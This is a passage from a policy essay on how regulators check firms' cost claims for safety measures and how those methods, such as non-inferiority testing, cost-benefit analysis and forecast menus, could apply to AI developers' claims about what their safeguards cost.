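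Average productivity across an industry can also rise without any firm gaining, if the less productive ones close. Lu and Pless (2025), in *Can Environmental Regulation Enhance Productivity?*, found that a Chinese rule from the late 1990s raised productivity by 5 per cent on average among regulated firms in less polluting industries and left it stable in more polluting ones. Part of the gain came from firms closing, and the owners of those firms bore a cost. Profits can also move differently from productivity. Earnhart found that tighter limits on waste water meaningfully lowered the profitability of listed chemical manufacturers.

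A measure can pay for itself, and a claim that a particular one does may well be true. In general, though, savings are much more likely to cover only part of a measure's cost.

### Savings that OSHA forecast

Simpson reads the Office of Technology Assessment's review of eight workplace rules, *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), as suggesting that two of the rules had negative costs. The review supports that conclusion for at most one of them.

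OSHA forecast savings for two rules. It expected its 1988 rule on mechanical power presses to cost industry $49m to $77m a year and save $182m through higher productivity. Almost no firm adopted the technology, because the rule required an independent organisation to certify each press and none came forward, largely for fear of lawsuits. OSHA expected its 1989 rule on platforms for maintaining tall buildings to produce a net saving of $1.7m a year. Developers then put up only 20 to 40 per cent as many tall buildings as OSHA had assumed, and the outcome was between a saving of $600,000 and a cost of $400,000.

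Both rules relaxed an existing restriction. The first let factories trigger a press with an electronic sensor, and the second let building owners choose among more ways of steadying a platform. The promised savings were supposed to come from that extra freedom, so neither case shows that a stricter duty pays for itself. They do show that savings, like costs, can be overestimated.

Four of the other rules did benefit production. The new vinyl chloride process, for instance, raised productivity and earned licence fees for the companies that developed it. Firms still spent money to comply with all four, and the review doesn't put a value on most of the production gains, so it doesn't show whether any of them paid for itself.

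### The alignment bonus and the negative alignment tax

The best-known early claim of this kind in AI came from Anthropic. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) trained models of several sizes to be both helpful and harmless. The small models got worse at standard tests. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than before when the prompt contained no worked examples, and about as well as before when it contained some. Bai and colleagues called the gain an alignment bonus. One plausible reading is that the training made existing knowledge easier to use, as worked examples also do.

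That result is now mainly of historical interest. Even then, size alone did not guarantee a bonus. GPT-3 was more than three times as large, and it lost performance on some tests when OpenAI trained it on human feedback.

AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, argued in a 2024 essay, *The case for a negative alignment tax*, that researchers were wrong to assume alignment must reduce performance. Its example is training on human feedback, which began as alignment research and turned out to make chatbots far more useful. The essay adds that if researchers can find more methods like this, developers will adopt them out of self-interest.

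OpenAI had claimed a negative alignment tax in mathematics a year earlier. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) trained one model to grade each step of a solution and another to grade only the final answer, then used each to pick the best of many attempts. The step grader's picks were correct on 78.2 per cent of 500 problems, compared with 72.4 per cent for the answer grader's. This is good evidence of a gain in performance. The paper also argued that a model rewarded for sound steps is more likely to reason in ways people endorse, but the experiment did not measure this safety benefit.

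These methods all help a model do what its user wants. A measure that withholds dangerous help, by contrast, makes the model less useful to whoever wanted that help. Better engineering can bring the loss to legitimate users close to zero, as it did with the extra computation Anthropic's filters require, but refusing a chemistry question probably can't make the answer better. In Porter and van der Linde's terms, a more precise filter is like cheaper waste treatment.

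When developers combine safety measures with measures that improve helpfulness, the gains from the second can hide the losses from the first. Bai and colleagues trained for helpfulness and harmlessness together and found that the two aims often conflicted. Comparing the finished model with the model before this training shows a gain. To find how much the harmlessness training reduced helpfulness, one would have to compare the finished model with one trained only to be helpful.

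Newer results also don't show a safeguard with no loss of helpfulness. Sun and colleagues' method preserved reasoning but increased refusals of harmless questions, and GPT-5 was a more capable model than o3 apart from any safeguard, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the safeguard's effect.

Tice and colleagues claim only that their synthetic documents lower performance a little, but someone could easily use their results to claim more. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, one version that received the documents late scored 37 per cent, compared with 35 for the ordinary model. Quoted alone, that result would look like a negative tax, but the same version lost 8 points on PIQA. If a safeguard has no effect and a researcher runs seven independent tests, there is about a 16 per cent chance that at least one will show a statistically significant gain.

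### Safety scores that track capability

A claim that safety pays for itself can also be wrong because what was measured as safety is mostly general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) tested for this by combining each model's results on ordinary capability tests into one score, then checking how strongly results on each safety benchmark correlated with that score across many models. Many benchmarks correlated strongly, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Others did not, such as tests of whether a model resists attempts to make it give harmful answers.

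On a benchmark of the first kind, a developer that trains a larger model on more data will raise both its safety score and its capability score. It could then report that its safety work had made the model more useful, even if it had done no safety work. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing". The benchmark may still measure something worth having, since people want truthful models, but a higher score can't show that a particular safeguard produced the improvement.

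The remedy is to start with two copies of the same model, apply the safeguard to one, and see whether safety improves by more than any change in ability would predict. Tice and colleagues' documents pass this check because they made the model much less misaligned but slightly less capable, so greater ability can't explain the improvement. The check also works for safeguards that barely reduce capability. When Tice and colleagues instead removed text about AI from the training data, misaligned answers before the later training fell from 45 to 31 per cent, and the finished model's average capability score was 48, compared with 49 for the ordinary model.

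### Why "no significant loss" is weak evidence

Developers and researchers often support a claim of zero cost by reporting that a safeguard caused no statistically significant loss. A small enough test will nearly always produce that result. Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of questions correctly with and without a safeguard, and somebody tests each version on its own random set of *n* questions. The 95 per cent margin of error on the difference is

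1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / *n*).

With 500 questions, the margin of error is about 5 points either way, so the test would probably not detect a 4-point drop caused by the safeguard. Narrowing the margin to 1 point takes about 12,300 questions.

A paired test is much more efficient. The tester gives both versions the same questions and looks only at those where one succeeds and the other fails. If *d* is the share of such questions, and the two kinds of change nearly balance, the margin is roughly

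1.96 × √(*d* / *n*).

If the two versions differ on 4 per cent of questions, the tester needs only about 1,500 questions to measure the safeguard's effect to within 1 point. The reduction in questions is smaller if the model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, because some of the differences are then unrelated to the safeguard.

Pairing narrows the range, but failing to find a loss still doesn't show that the loss is small. Medical researchers face the same problem when they want to show that a new drug is not much worse than an old one, so they use a non-inferiority test. Before the trial, they set a margin, the largest loss they would accept, and they claim success only if the whole 95 per cent range lies on the acceptable side of it.

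In the table, the safeguard makes the model fail 2.4 per cent of questions it used to get right and succeed on 1.6 per cent it used to get wrong. The acceptable loss is 2 points.

| Questions | Change in score | 95% range | Ordinary test | Non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | −0.8 | −2.6 to +1.0 | No significant loss | Fails |
| 2,000 | −0.8 | −1.7 to +0.1 | No significant loss | Passes |
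| 5,000 | −0.8 | −1.4 to −0.2 | Significant loss | Passes |

The first row could mislead readers, because a developer can truthfully report no significant loss from a test that can't rule out a loss of 2.6 points. In the last row, the developer has to report a significant loss but has much better evidence that the loss is small.

The tester should justify the margin by what users would lose. If a model handles a billion requests a year worth 50p each, and a failed request loses its whole value, each percentage point of failed requests loses users £5m a year. A 2-point margin therefore allows a loss of up to £10m a year. A filter could also pass while wrongly blocking 0.5 per cent of requests, or while ruining the model for a small group such as virologists. Before seeing the results, the tester should therefore set a separate margin for each group likely to suffer.

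Adding test questions also can't remove the luck involved in training. Two training runs on identical data produce slightly different models, so a comparison between one run with a safeguard and one without mixes the safeguard's effect with chance. Tice and colleagues compared single runs, so their results have this problem. The standard PIQA test has 1,838 questions, which puts the error from the choice of questions at about 3 points. That error is too small to explain the 11-point drop in the version that had the documents throughout, but an unlucky training run might explain part of it. The choice of questions alone could account for the 2-point gain on GSM8K. A filter added to a finished model avoids the problem of training luck because it requires no retraining.

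Research on the Porter hypothesis has also had methodological problems. *Do Painless Environmental Policies Exist?* (2000) describes experiments whose results seemed to support the hypothesis because the methods didn't adequately separate the causes of productivity growth.

### What developers tell customers and regulators

A developer has an incentive to understate the cost of its safeguards when selling a model to customers, and to overstate it when opposing a bill that would require those safeguards. Anyone judging its claims should compare what it tells customers with what it tells legislators.

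Porter and van der Linde cite Dow and three other companies as examples of firms that saved money. When Palmer and colleagues asked, officials at all four said that environmental protection was a significant net cost to their company. Both accounts could be true, because the first described particular projects and the second described a whole programme.

AI developers' statements can differ for equally innocent reasons. A developer might tell customers that its filter blocks fewer than one request in a thousand, and tell a regulator that it stops one in five tasks for security professionals. Both could be accurate. Before concluding that two statements contradict each other, the reader should check that they concern the same safeguard, model version, group of users and baseline. They should also be close in date, because a filter can improve a great deal in two months. If the statements still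 differ, the developer should be able to explain why.

A developer's statements against its own interest deserve the most weight. If it warns customers that a safeguard often interrupts biology work, that is good evidence that the safeguard makes the model less helpful, since the warning may lose sales. An admission to a regulator that compliance is cheap is also good evidence. If the developer has instead given customers a low figure and regulators a high one, the true cost probably lies between the two.

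Statements to investors are a useful third source, because American securities law penalises companies for misleading investors about important matters. A listed developer that tells legislators a safeguard would severely damage its business should have told its shareholders something similar.

Researchers who invent a safety technique also have a reason to describe its tax as minimal, because developers, as Tice and colleagues write, are more likely to adopt a technique if its tax is low. This incentive is a reason to read their results for each test and not just the summary, but it is no reason to distrust their data, which they published in full.

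### Zero cost and gross disproportion

If a safeguard costs nothing or saves the firm money, the gross disproportion test makes it compulsory, however little risk it removes and whatever the disproportion factor. If a regulator applied this test, a developer that tells customers its safeguard is free would have no argument about cost. The only remaining question would be whether the safeguard removes any risk, so relying on a safety score that merely tracks capability would do the most damage here.

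A regulator rarely needs to know whether a safeguard's cost is exactly zero. Suppose lost usefulness counts as a cost, and each point on the 500-question test in the table is worth £5m a year. The loss could be as high as £13m. If the safeguard removes risk worth £20m a year and the factor is 3, the threshold is £60m, so the developer must adopt the safeguard even if the loss is £13m. If the risk is worth only £3m, the threshold is £9m and the test is too small to decide the matter. With 2,000 questions and the same results, the highest plausible loss would fall to about £8.5m, which is below the threshold, and the developer would have to adopt the safeguard.

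## How regulators check cost figures and encourage honest ones

Safety regulators have handled disputed cost figures for decades, and the outcome often depends on who has the burden of proof. In Britain a firm must show that a measure would cost too much, while in the United States the workplace regulator must show that an industry can bear the cost.

### The burden of proof in Britain

Under section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, a firm accused of doing too little must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. This reverses the usual burden of proof in a criminal trial. According to *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, lower courts disagreed about the rule until the Court of Appeal upheld it in *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* in December 2002, partly because a firm knows better than a prosecutor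 what precautions it could have taken.

Inspectors first look for relevant good practice, meaning the controls that normally suffice for a hazard of that kind, and most cases never reach a calculation. *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation issued to its inspectors in October 2025, reduces the rest of the assessment to asking what more the firm could do and why it shouldn't do it. The firm can support its answer with a cost-benefit analysis but can't rely on one alone, and it can't use one to reject good practice unless its alternative works at least as well.

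Regulators have little established practice in frontier AI to check claims against. For novel hazards, ONR treats good practice as only a starting point and expects the firm to document the options it considered, including partial measures and combinations. Under the same approach, an AI developer that had priced only a filter adding 24 per cent to its computing bill would have to explain why it had not looked at cheaper designs.

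ONR also ignores whether the firm can afford the measure. It holds every firm to the same standard, whatever its size or resources.

### Which costs a firm may count

A firm may count the price of buying, installing and running a safety measure, the training it requires, and profit lost while the plant is shut. ONR warns inspectors to make sure these figures are not "over-inflated". Suppose a power station makes £1m profit a day and must close for 30 days of maintenance anyway. If a safety measure extends the closure by four days, the owner may count £4m of lost profit, not £34m.

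A draft of HSE's checklist for inspectors, *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), hosted by the UK Onshore Pipeline Operators' Association (UKOPA), contains more tests of this kind. Oil that stays in the ground during the work counts as deferred production, so the firm may claim little more than the interest on the delayed income. If lost production is the main argument against a measure, the firm must show that doing the work during planned downtime would not change the result. The firm may also claim only the cost of what the measure needs, with no "gold plating". In a circular on hazardous installations, since withdrawn, HSE likewise asked for costs "not needlessly inflated".

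The firm must then subtract the measure's savings from its cost. For example, a safeguard might cost £50m, save the firm £10m in repairs and remove risk worth £15m. With a disproportion factor of 3, the firm may omit it only if the cost is above £45m. The gross cost exceeds that threshold but the net cost of £40m does not, so the firm must adopt the safeguard. Some firms count such savings as a benefit instead, which the draft checklist describes as a bias in favour of safety because the factor then multiplies the savings too. In the example, this would raise the threshold to £75m.

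For AI, these rules matter most in how they treat lost usefulness, and the nearest comparison is with railways. ORR's *Internal guidance on cost benefit analysis (CBA)* (2016), from Britain's rail regulator, lets a company count the revenue it loses if a safety measure slows its trains, but not the inconvenience to passengers, except where it pays them compensation. The UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025), a set of principles for the nuclear industry, likewise limits the comparison of risk and sacrifice to those of the duty holder's own business.

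By analogy, a developer could count the subscriptions it loses because its model refuses chemistry questions, but not the time a chemist wastes if the chemist stays and pays the same price. This is close to the narrow reading of "sacrifice", and it gives the regulator something to audit, because cancelled subscriptions, unlike most wasted time, leave a record.

### Uncertain figures and disproportion factors

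HSE expects a firm to vary its assumptions and report how the result changes, particularly when the firm is arguing against a measure. The draft checklist has a rough rule for this. If the inputs could be wrong by a factor of three, a cost less than three times the threshold is not compelling evidence, unless the firm has already used the extreme value. The developer in the first worked example claimed £100m against a threshold of £60m, which is about 1.7 times the threshold, so the claim would fail if its inputs were that uncertain.

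The checklist also shows how little a firm might have to spend to prevent even a dreadful accident. In its example, an explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people and injure 240, but the chance of it is 1 in 100,000 a year over the plant's 25-year life. Eliminating that risk is worth £8,200 at 2003 values. A disproportion factor above 10 is unlikely, according to the draft, so the firm might have to spend up to about £82,000. If the chance were 1 in 1,000 a year, the limit would be £8.2m. Nobody can estimate the chance that a model helps someone cause a catastrophe to within a factor of 100, so in such cases it may not matter whether a safeguard costs £5m or £10m.

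ONR still cites the factors of 2, 3 and 10 from the Sizewell B inquiry. HSE's withdrawn circular used a factor of 1, or possibly 2, for risks close to broadly acceptable and at least 10 for risks on the edge of intolerable. In *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), the pipeline operators' trade association UKOPA recommends 10, the top of the usual range, to members that have not set their own figure. It values a prevented death at a minimum of about £2.5m.

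The test may change. In November 2025 a government taskforce on nuclear regulation proposed asking whether a measure is proportionate instead of whether its cost is grossly disproportionate. It was following the Supreme Court, which in *Baker v Quantum* called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the statute, as Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* explains. The government accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in principle in March 2026, but Minhinick notes in *Building our nuclear nation* that it intends to meet some of them by other means. According to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, the government will define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, which suggests that the phrase will survive. In *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, Wangmo (2026) reports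 that an assessment at the end of September found significant progress on only 10 recommendations, with some clarifications of risk definitions more than 90 days late.

Even when the burden is on the firm, the regulator needs to be able to judge what the firm submits. NERA Economic Consulting's *Economic impact of ONR regulation* advised ONR to learn more about the costs its decisions impose, to use economic advice on some issues and to refine its guidance on gross disproportion. ONR accepted the advice. If a specialist regulator with a handful of licensed operators needed this advice, a new AI regulator will probably need economists from the start.

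### Lost profits under European chemicals law

The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) assesses claims more like an AI developer's. Under REACH, a company that wants to keep using one of the most hazardous listed substances must apply for authorisation. If it can't show that the risk is adequately controlled, it must show that the benefits to society outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists. Applicants usually claim that a refusal would force them to close a production line or move it abroad. ECHA's committee for socio-economic analysis checks whether this response is believable, then whether the company has valued it properly.

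The committee does not accept lost profits for the whole period of the authorisation. In a 2021 note on producer surplus, which is roughly suppliers' profit, it set a default of two years where suitable alternatives are available in general and four years where they are not. It reasons that society loses less than the company does, because competitors take over the customers, staff find other jobs, and capital moves to other uses. This happens sooner where alternatives are already in use elsewhere.

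Suppose an applicant earns €10m a year from a process and asks for a 12-year authorisation. It would claim €120m before discounting, but the committee would count €40m or €20m.

The same reasoning applies to a developer that says a safeguard would make it withdraw a model. If a rival offers a similar model that meets the rule, most users will switch within months, and the lasting loss is the difference between the two models. The committee's defaults of two or four years may be too long for an industry that replaces its products several times a year. But those defaults rest on a judgement about how fast chemical markets adjust, and nobody has worked out the equivalent for AI.

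### Experience and feasibility in US rules

EPA tries to forecast some of the savings that earlier forecasters missed. In the third edition of its *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses* (December 2024), the agency asks analysts to consider how costs may fall as firms gain experience, and to give evidence for the rate of decline they choose. It also asks them to include in the baseline any improvements that would have happened without the regulation.

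EPA has gone furthest in its rules for vehicles and engines. In several of them it assumed that the variable cost of a new part falls by 20 per cent each time cumulative production doubles. After *n* doublings, a part that first cost *C* costs

*C* × 0.8^*n*.

If manufacturers make a million parts a year and each costs $100 at first, the cost is $80 after the second year, $64 after the fourth and $51 after the eighth. The cost falls quickly at first and then more slowly, because each doubling of total production takes twice as long as the one before.

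A learning curve suits a factory that repeats the same task. It would not have predicted what happened with Anthropic's weapons filters, whose computing overhead fell from 23.7 per cent to about 1 per cent in about a year. If overhead fell by 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output, that reduction would take 14 doublings, or a 16,000-fold increase in output. Most of the reduction came from a new design, and a learning rate cannot predict when engineers will develop one.

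OSHA, by contrast, is required by statute to protect workers from toxic substances "to the extent feasible". In a 1981 case about the cotton dust rule, the Supreme Court read "feasible" as "capable of being done". OSHA therefore doesn't have to show that the benefits of such a rule exceed its costs, but it must prove that the rule is technologically and economically feasible. To prove technological feasibility, it must show that a typical firm can meet the exposure limit in most of its operations, and it may rely on equipment that is still in development. To prove economic feasibility, it must estimate the cost and show that the rule is unlikely to threaten the industry's existence or competitive structure, even if some weak firms may close.

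OSHA first compares a rule's yearly cost with the industry's finances. If the cost is below 1 per cent of revenue and 10 per cent of profit, OSHA presumes that the industry can bear it. If the cost is above either limit, OSHA looks more closely. For a developer with $10bn in revenue, the first limit would be $100m. The second cannot be applied to a developer that makes a loss, because there is no profit to compare the cost with.

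The screen makes small exaggerations harmless. If a safeguard costs $5m and the developer claims $50m, the result is the same. But the test doesn't count lost usefulness until it shows up in the accounts, and it is almost entirely a test of affordability, which ONR refuses to consider.

### Why the Treasury adds to project costs

The UK Treasury corrects figures in the opposite direction. Under its Green Book, the manual for judging public spending, officials raise the estimated cost of a project to allow for optimism bias, the tendency of people who propose projects to underestimate expense and delay. The standard uplifts come from the consultancy Mott MacDonald's 2002 study of 50 large public projects. For capital spending, they run up to 44 per cent for ordinary civil engineering, 66 per cent for unusual civil engineering and 200 per cent for equipment and development projects, a category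 that includes software. Officials start near the top of the range and reduce the uplift as the project's sponsor shows it has dealt with particular risks.

The method suits AI because it replaces an argument about one forecast with the record of similar forecasts. But the uplift is meant to correct low estimates from sponsors who want approval. A developer that opposes a safeguard may already overstate its cost, and adding an uplift could make the exaggeration worse.

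ORR already faces this difficulty. It expects safety costs to include an allowance for optimism bias, even though the company may not want to do the work. If a rail company estimates a measure at £50m and adds 44 per cent, the cost becomes £72m, which would exceed a £60m threshold and excuse the company from carrying out the measure. ORR therefore asks for the result both with and without the allowance, so that an inspector can see when the allowance alone has changed the outcome.

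### Ofgem's menu

All of these methods check a figure after a firm has produced it. Economists have also designed schemes in which a firm earns the most money by giving an honest figure. Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, used one for more than a decade.

Ofgem decides how much the companies that own local electricity and gas networks may collect from customers. If it simply allowed whatever they forecast, they would forecast too much. In 2004 it began to offer electricity networks a menu, which it later called the Information Quality Incentive. A company's forecast determined its spending allowance, the share it kept of any underspend (or paid of any overspend), and a fixed payment:

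gain = share × (allowance − actual cost) + fixed payment.

The table uses rounded terms close to those of the 2004 menu, for a company whose costs Ofgem has put at £100m.

| | Forecasts £100m | Forecasts £120m | Forecasts £140m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowance | £105m | £110m | £115m |
| Share kept or paid | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Fixed payment | +£2.5m | +£0.5m | −£2.5m |
| Gain if actual cost is £100m | **+£4.5m** | +£3.5m | +£0.5m |
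| Gain if actual cost is £120m | −£3.5m | **−£2.5m** | −£3.5m |
| Gain if actual cost is £140m | −£11.5m | −£8.5m | **−£7.5m** |

The company does best by forecasting what it expects to spend, whatever the amount. A company that expects to spend £100m could forecast £140m and gain £10m of allowance, but it would keep only 20 per cent of the underspend and lose £5m of fixed payment. A company that expects to spend £140m wants a small share of any underspend or overspend, because it expects to overspend and will have to pay its share. Under these terms, a forecast that is £20m too high or too low costs the company £1m, and one that is £40m too high or too low costs £4m.

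A company that is unsure of its costs should report the average of the possible outcomes, because its gain changes linearly with actual cost. Simpson defined an unbiased forecast the same way. The company still has a reason to cut costs after making its forecast, because it keeps 20p to 40p of every pound it saves.

The menu's weakness is that companies can influence Ofgem's own estimate. Suppose a company that will spend £100m persuades Ofgem that the right benchmark is £110m. If the same terms apply in proportion, an honest forecast earns it about £9.2m instead of £4.5m. Ofgem built its benchmarks partly from data the companies supplied, so under the menu some of the exaggeration moved to the earlier stage when Ofgem set the benchmarks.

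Ofgem dropped the scheme for the price controls that began in 2021 (2023 for local electricity networks). It thought the menu was complicated and saw little sign that it had improved forecasts, while network companies were making high returns, partly by spending less than their allowances. The replacement, the Business Plan Incentive, relied more on evidence. Companies could earn or lose up to 2 per cent of their planned spending. If Ofgem could check a cost independently, a company earned a reward for planning to spend less than Ofgem's figure. It paid a penalty on costs that Ofgem removed as poorly justified. Companies also kept a larger share of any underspend if Ofgem could check a larger proportion of their costs.

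### Kwerel's scheme

The economist Evan Kwerel examined the same problem for pollution in a 1977 paper, *To Tell the Truth*. In his model, a regulator knows how much harm each extra unit of pollution does but has to ask firms what cutting pollution costs them. If the regulator plans to charge for each unit emitted, firms will understate their costs so that it expects a low charge to be enough. If it plans to issue a limited number of tradable permits, firms will overstate their costs so that it issues more permits and the price falls.

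Suppose firms emit 100 units without controls. When emissions are *E*, cutting one more unit costs them 100 − *E* pounds, and one more unit does *E* pounds of harm. The best level is 50 units, where the cost and the harm are both £50. The regulator will aim for 70 units if the firms exaggerate their cost by reporting 140 − *E*, and for 30 units if they understate it by reporting 60 − *E*.

| What firms pay per unit | Understate | Tell the truth | Overstate |
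|---|---|---|---|
| Charge only | £30 | £50 | £70 |
| Permits only | £70 | £50 | £30 |
| Permits with a buy-back | £70 | £50 | £70 |

The bottom row is Kwerel's scheme. The regulator sells permits and promises to buy back any that firms don't use, at a price equal to the harm from one more unit at the target level. If firms overstate their costs, the regulator issues 70 permits but will pay £70 for each spare one, so none sells for less. If they understate their costs, the buy-back price is only £30, but the regulator issues just 30 permits and scarcity drives the price up to £70. In the example, firms' total bill for permits and clean-up is £4,550 if they lie in either direction, compared with £3,750 if they tell the truth.

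The proof depends on several conditions. Honesty is each firm's best policy if the others are honest too, so firms that collude might do better. No single firm can be large enough to move the permit price. Firms must also pay for their permits, because a firm that gets many of them free may welcome a high price. Finally, Kwerel assumes that the regulator knows the harm.

### What an AI regulator could borrow

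A regulator could adopt most of the checks on evidence now, without a new market, if it can demand a developer's records and disregard figures the developer fails to support.

| Tool | Could an AI regulator use it now? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Firm must prove excessive cost (HSE, ONR) | Yes, if the law sets a cost test | A legal duty with the burden on the developer |
| Subtract savings and work due anyway | Yes | Access to accounts and release plans |
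| Document cheaper and partial options | Yes | Engineers who can judge them |
| Cap the years of lost profit (ECHA) | Yes | A defensible figure for how fast users switch |
| Learning rates (EPA) | Only roughly | Cost data for several versions of a safeguard |
| Share of revenue (OSHA) | Yes | Revenue figures |
| Correction from past errors (Green Book) | Not yet | A record of developers' forecasts and outcomes |
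| Menu of forecasts (Ofgem) | No | Control over the developer's income |
| Permits with a buy-back (Kwerel) | No | A countable harm and a competitive market |

Ofgem could reward an accurate forecast because it controlled what the companies collected from customers. AI developers set their own prices, so a regulator has no allowance to adjust. But a government buying a specially safeguarded model pays the developer and could write a menu into the contract, though nobody appears to have tried this.

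Fining developers for inaccurate forecasts, instead of using a menu like Ofgem's, would backfire. A developer that had predicted its filter would block 1 per cent of harmless requests could avoid the fine by setting the filter to block 1 per cent, even if it could have blocked fewer. Ofgem's menu avoids this problem because a company that wastes money to match its forecast bears part of the loss.

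Kwerel's scheme would be even harder to apply to AI. Tons of sulphur dioxide are roughly interchangeable, but one answer that helps someone make a pathogen may do more harm than a million that explain how to pick a lock. Only a few companies build frontier models, so each could move the price of a permit. The regulator would also have to know how much harm each additional dangerous answer does, which is usually more uncertain than the cost of preventing it.

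His result is still useful as a guide to developers' motives. A developer that expects a fee for each dangerous answer has reason to understate the cost of safeguards, and one negotiating a cap has reason to overstate it. If a regulator asks for the figure before choosing between a fee and a cap, the developer has less idea which way to distort it.

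## How to discount a developer's cost claim

A regulator that can't reward honest forecasts must still decide how much of a claimed cost to believe. It can do so in five steps, stopping early if the answer becomes clear.

1. Work out how far the developer must have overstated its cost for the decision to change.
2. Use the record of past forecasts to estimate how likely an overstatement of that size is.
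3. Split the claim into parts and correct each part with the evidence for it.
4. If the answer is still unclear, run a time-limited trial, and decide what the developer must do meanwhile.
5. Whatever the decision, plan a later comparison of the forecast with the outcome.

The safeguard from the earlier example removes risk worth £20m a year. With a disproportion factor of 3, the developer may omit it only if it costs more than £60m a year. The developer claims that it costs £100m a year. These inputs and those added below are illustrative unless a source is named.

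### The break-even overstatement

The draft HSE checklist that UKOPA hosts compares the ratio of cost to benefit with the disproportion factor. The claimed cost is 5 times the benefit and the factor is 3, so the safeguard becomes compulsory only if the developer overstated its cost by a factor of more than 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.67.

This calculation can settle the matter by itself. If the developer had claimed £55m, the safeguard would be compulsory even without a discount. If it had claimed £600m, it would have to have overstated the cost tenfold for the safeguard to be compulsory, and only one of the 18 forecasts in Simpson's table was that far above the realised cost.

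The regulator should also decide at this point whether lost usefulness counts as a cost. Suppose the £100m consists of £20m for computing, £20m for engineering and £60m for usefulness lost to false blocks. If only the developer's own spending counts, the claim falls to £40m and the safeguard is compulsory even without a discount. The rest of the example assumes that lost usefulness counts.

### What the record says before anyone looks at the evidence

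Cost errors tend to multiply, so it makes sense to measure them as ratios. Let *R* be the claimed cost divided by the true cost, and assume that *R* is lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. If *m* is the median overstatement and *s* is the spread (the standard deviation of the logarithm), then

chance that the true cost is below £60m = 1 − Φ((ln 1.67 − ln *m*) / *s*),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. A spread of 0.7 means that about two-thirds of claims are between half and twice the median overstatement.

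| Median overstatement | Spread 0.5 | Spread 0.7 | Spread 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no typical error) | 15% | 23% | 29% |
| 1.5 | 42% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 64% | 60% | 58% |

The spread of 0.7 is a rough reading of Simpson's data. His 18 pairs of forecasts and outcomes have a spread of about 0.9, or about 0.7 without the most extreme pair, OSHA's lead rule. The lognormal shape fits the pairs reasonably well. With their median of about 1.1 and spread of 0.9, it would put 32 per cent of forecasts at more than 1.67 times the outcome, and six of the 18 (33 per cent) were that high.

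The median matters much more than the spread, and it is harder to choose. Simpson's 1.1 comes from regulators' forecasts, which are usually closer to the true cost than industry's. The dozen cases in The American Prospect point to a median above 2, but some of the later figures there were themselves forecasts. For a developer that opposes the safeguard, a median between 1.5 and 2 seems reasonable, though this is a judgement because nobody has a record of AI developers' forecasts and outcomes. If the duty were an outside audit, a kind of cost that firms have underestimated before, the median might be below 1. With a median of 0.75, the chance that the true cost is below £60m would be only 13 per cent.

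So the record gives a chance of 44 to 60 per cent, which is too close to even to settle the question. With a median overstatement of 2, the true cost is more likely than not to be below £60m, but its average is £64m because a few very expensive cases pull the average up, which is the skew Simpson warned about. The probability is the better guide to whether this developer's cost is above the threshold. The average matters more to a regulator deciding a hundred such cases and concerned with their total cost. In either case, the regulator needs evidence about this particular claim.

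### Splitting the claim

HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* follows the same order, starting with data from similar projects and then adjusting for the project in hand. For the safeguard, the adjustment looks like this:

| Part of the claim | Claimed | Accepted | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | £20m | £20m | The developer metered it |
| False blocks | £60m | £15m | Half the claimed rate, and users recover half the value |
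| Engineering | £20m | £10m–£30m | A forecast of work not yet done |
| Total | £100m | £45m–£65m | |

The regulator should accept the computing cost in full once it has checked that the figure includes only computing that the developer used for this safeguard and would not have used otherwise.

The developer calculated the cost of false blocks by assuming that its filter would wrongly block 1 per cent of 12 billion requests a year, each worth 50p, and that users would recover nothing:

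12bn × 0.01 × £0.50 = £60m.

The rate in a sample of real traffic is 0.5 per cent, which halves the loss. Users recover half of the remaining loss, which leaves £15m.

The recovered share deserves as much scrutiny as the block rate because, as the table shows, it can change the conclusion. According to an Anthropic help page, some requests that Opus 5's filters flag get no answer at all. Users recover more when a weaker model answers instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives some rough evidence from a single benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, which tests AI agents. Fable 5 passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it answered itself, and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6 per cent of the tasks that Fable 5's filters diverted to it. If the two sets of tasks were equally hard, diversion would preserve about 77 per cent of the value. The diverted tasks were probably a little easier, since Opus 4.8 passed only 15.8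 per cent when it took the test on its own, so the true figure may be closer to 70 per cent.

| Share of value recovered | Loss from false blocks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | £30m | £60m–£80m |
| Half | £15m | £45m–£65m |
| 70% | £9m | £39m–£59m |

With 70 per cent recovered, the whole range is below the threshold and the regulator can stop there.

Engineering costs are harder to estimate because the threshold is a yearly figure, while most of the money goes on building the safeguard. HSE discounts later costs, adds up all the costs over the appraisal period and divides by the number of years. Suppose the developer expects to spend £50m in the first year and £5m in each later year. Without discounting, the yearly cost is £20m if the safeguard lasts three years, £27.5m if it lasts two, and £9.5m if it lasts ten. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) uses ten years for regulations.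 Few AI models stay in use that long, but a developer can reuse much of a filter's code and training data on the next model. The range of £10m to £30m roughly covers these possibilities but leaves little room for a badly wrong forecast. If the build cost twice as much as expected and the safeguard lasted only two years, engineering alone would cost more than £50m a year.

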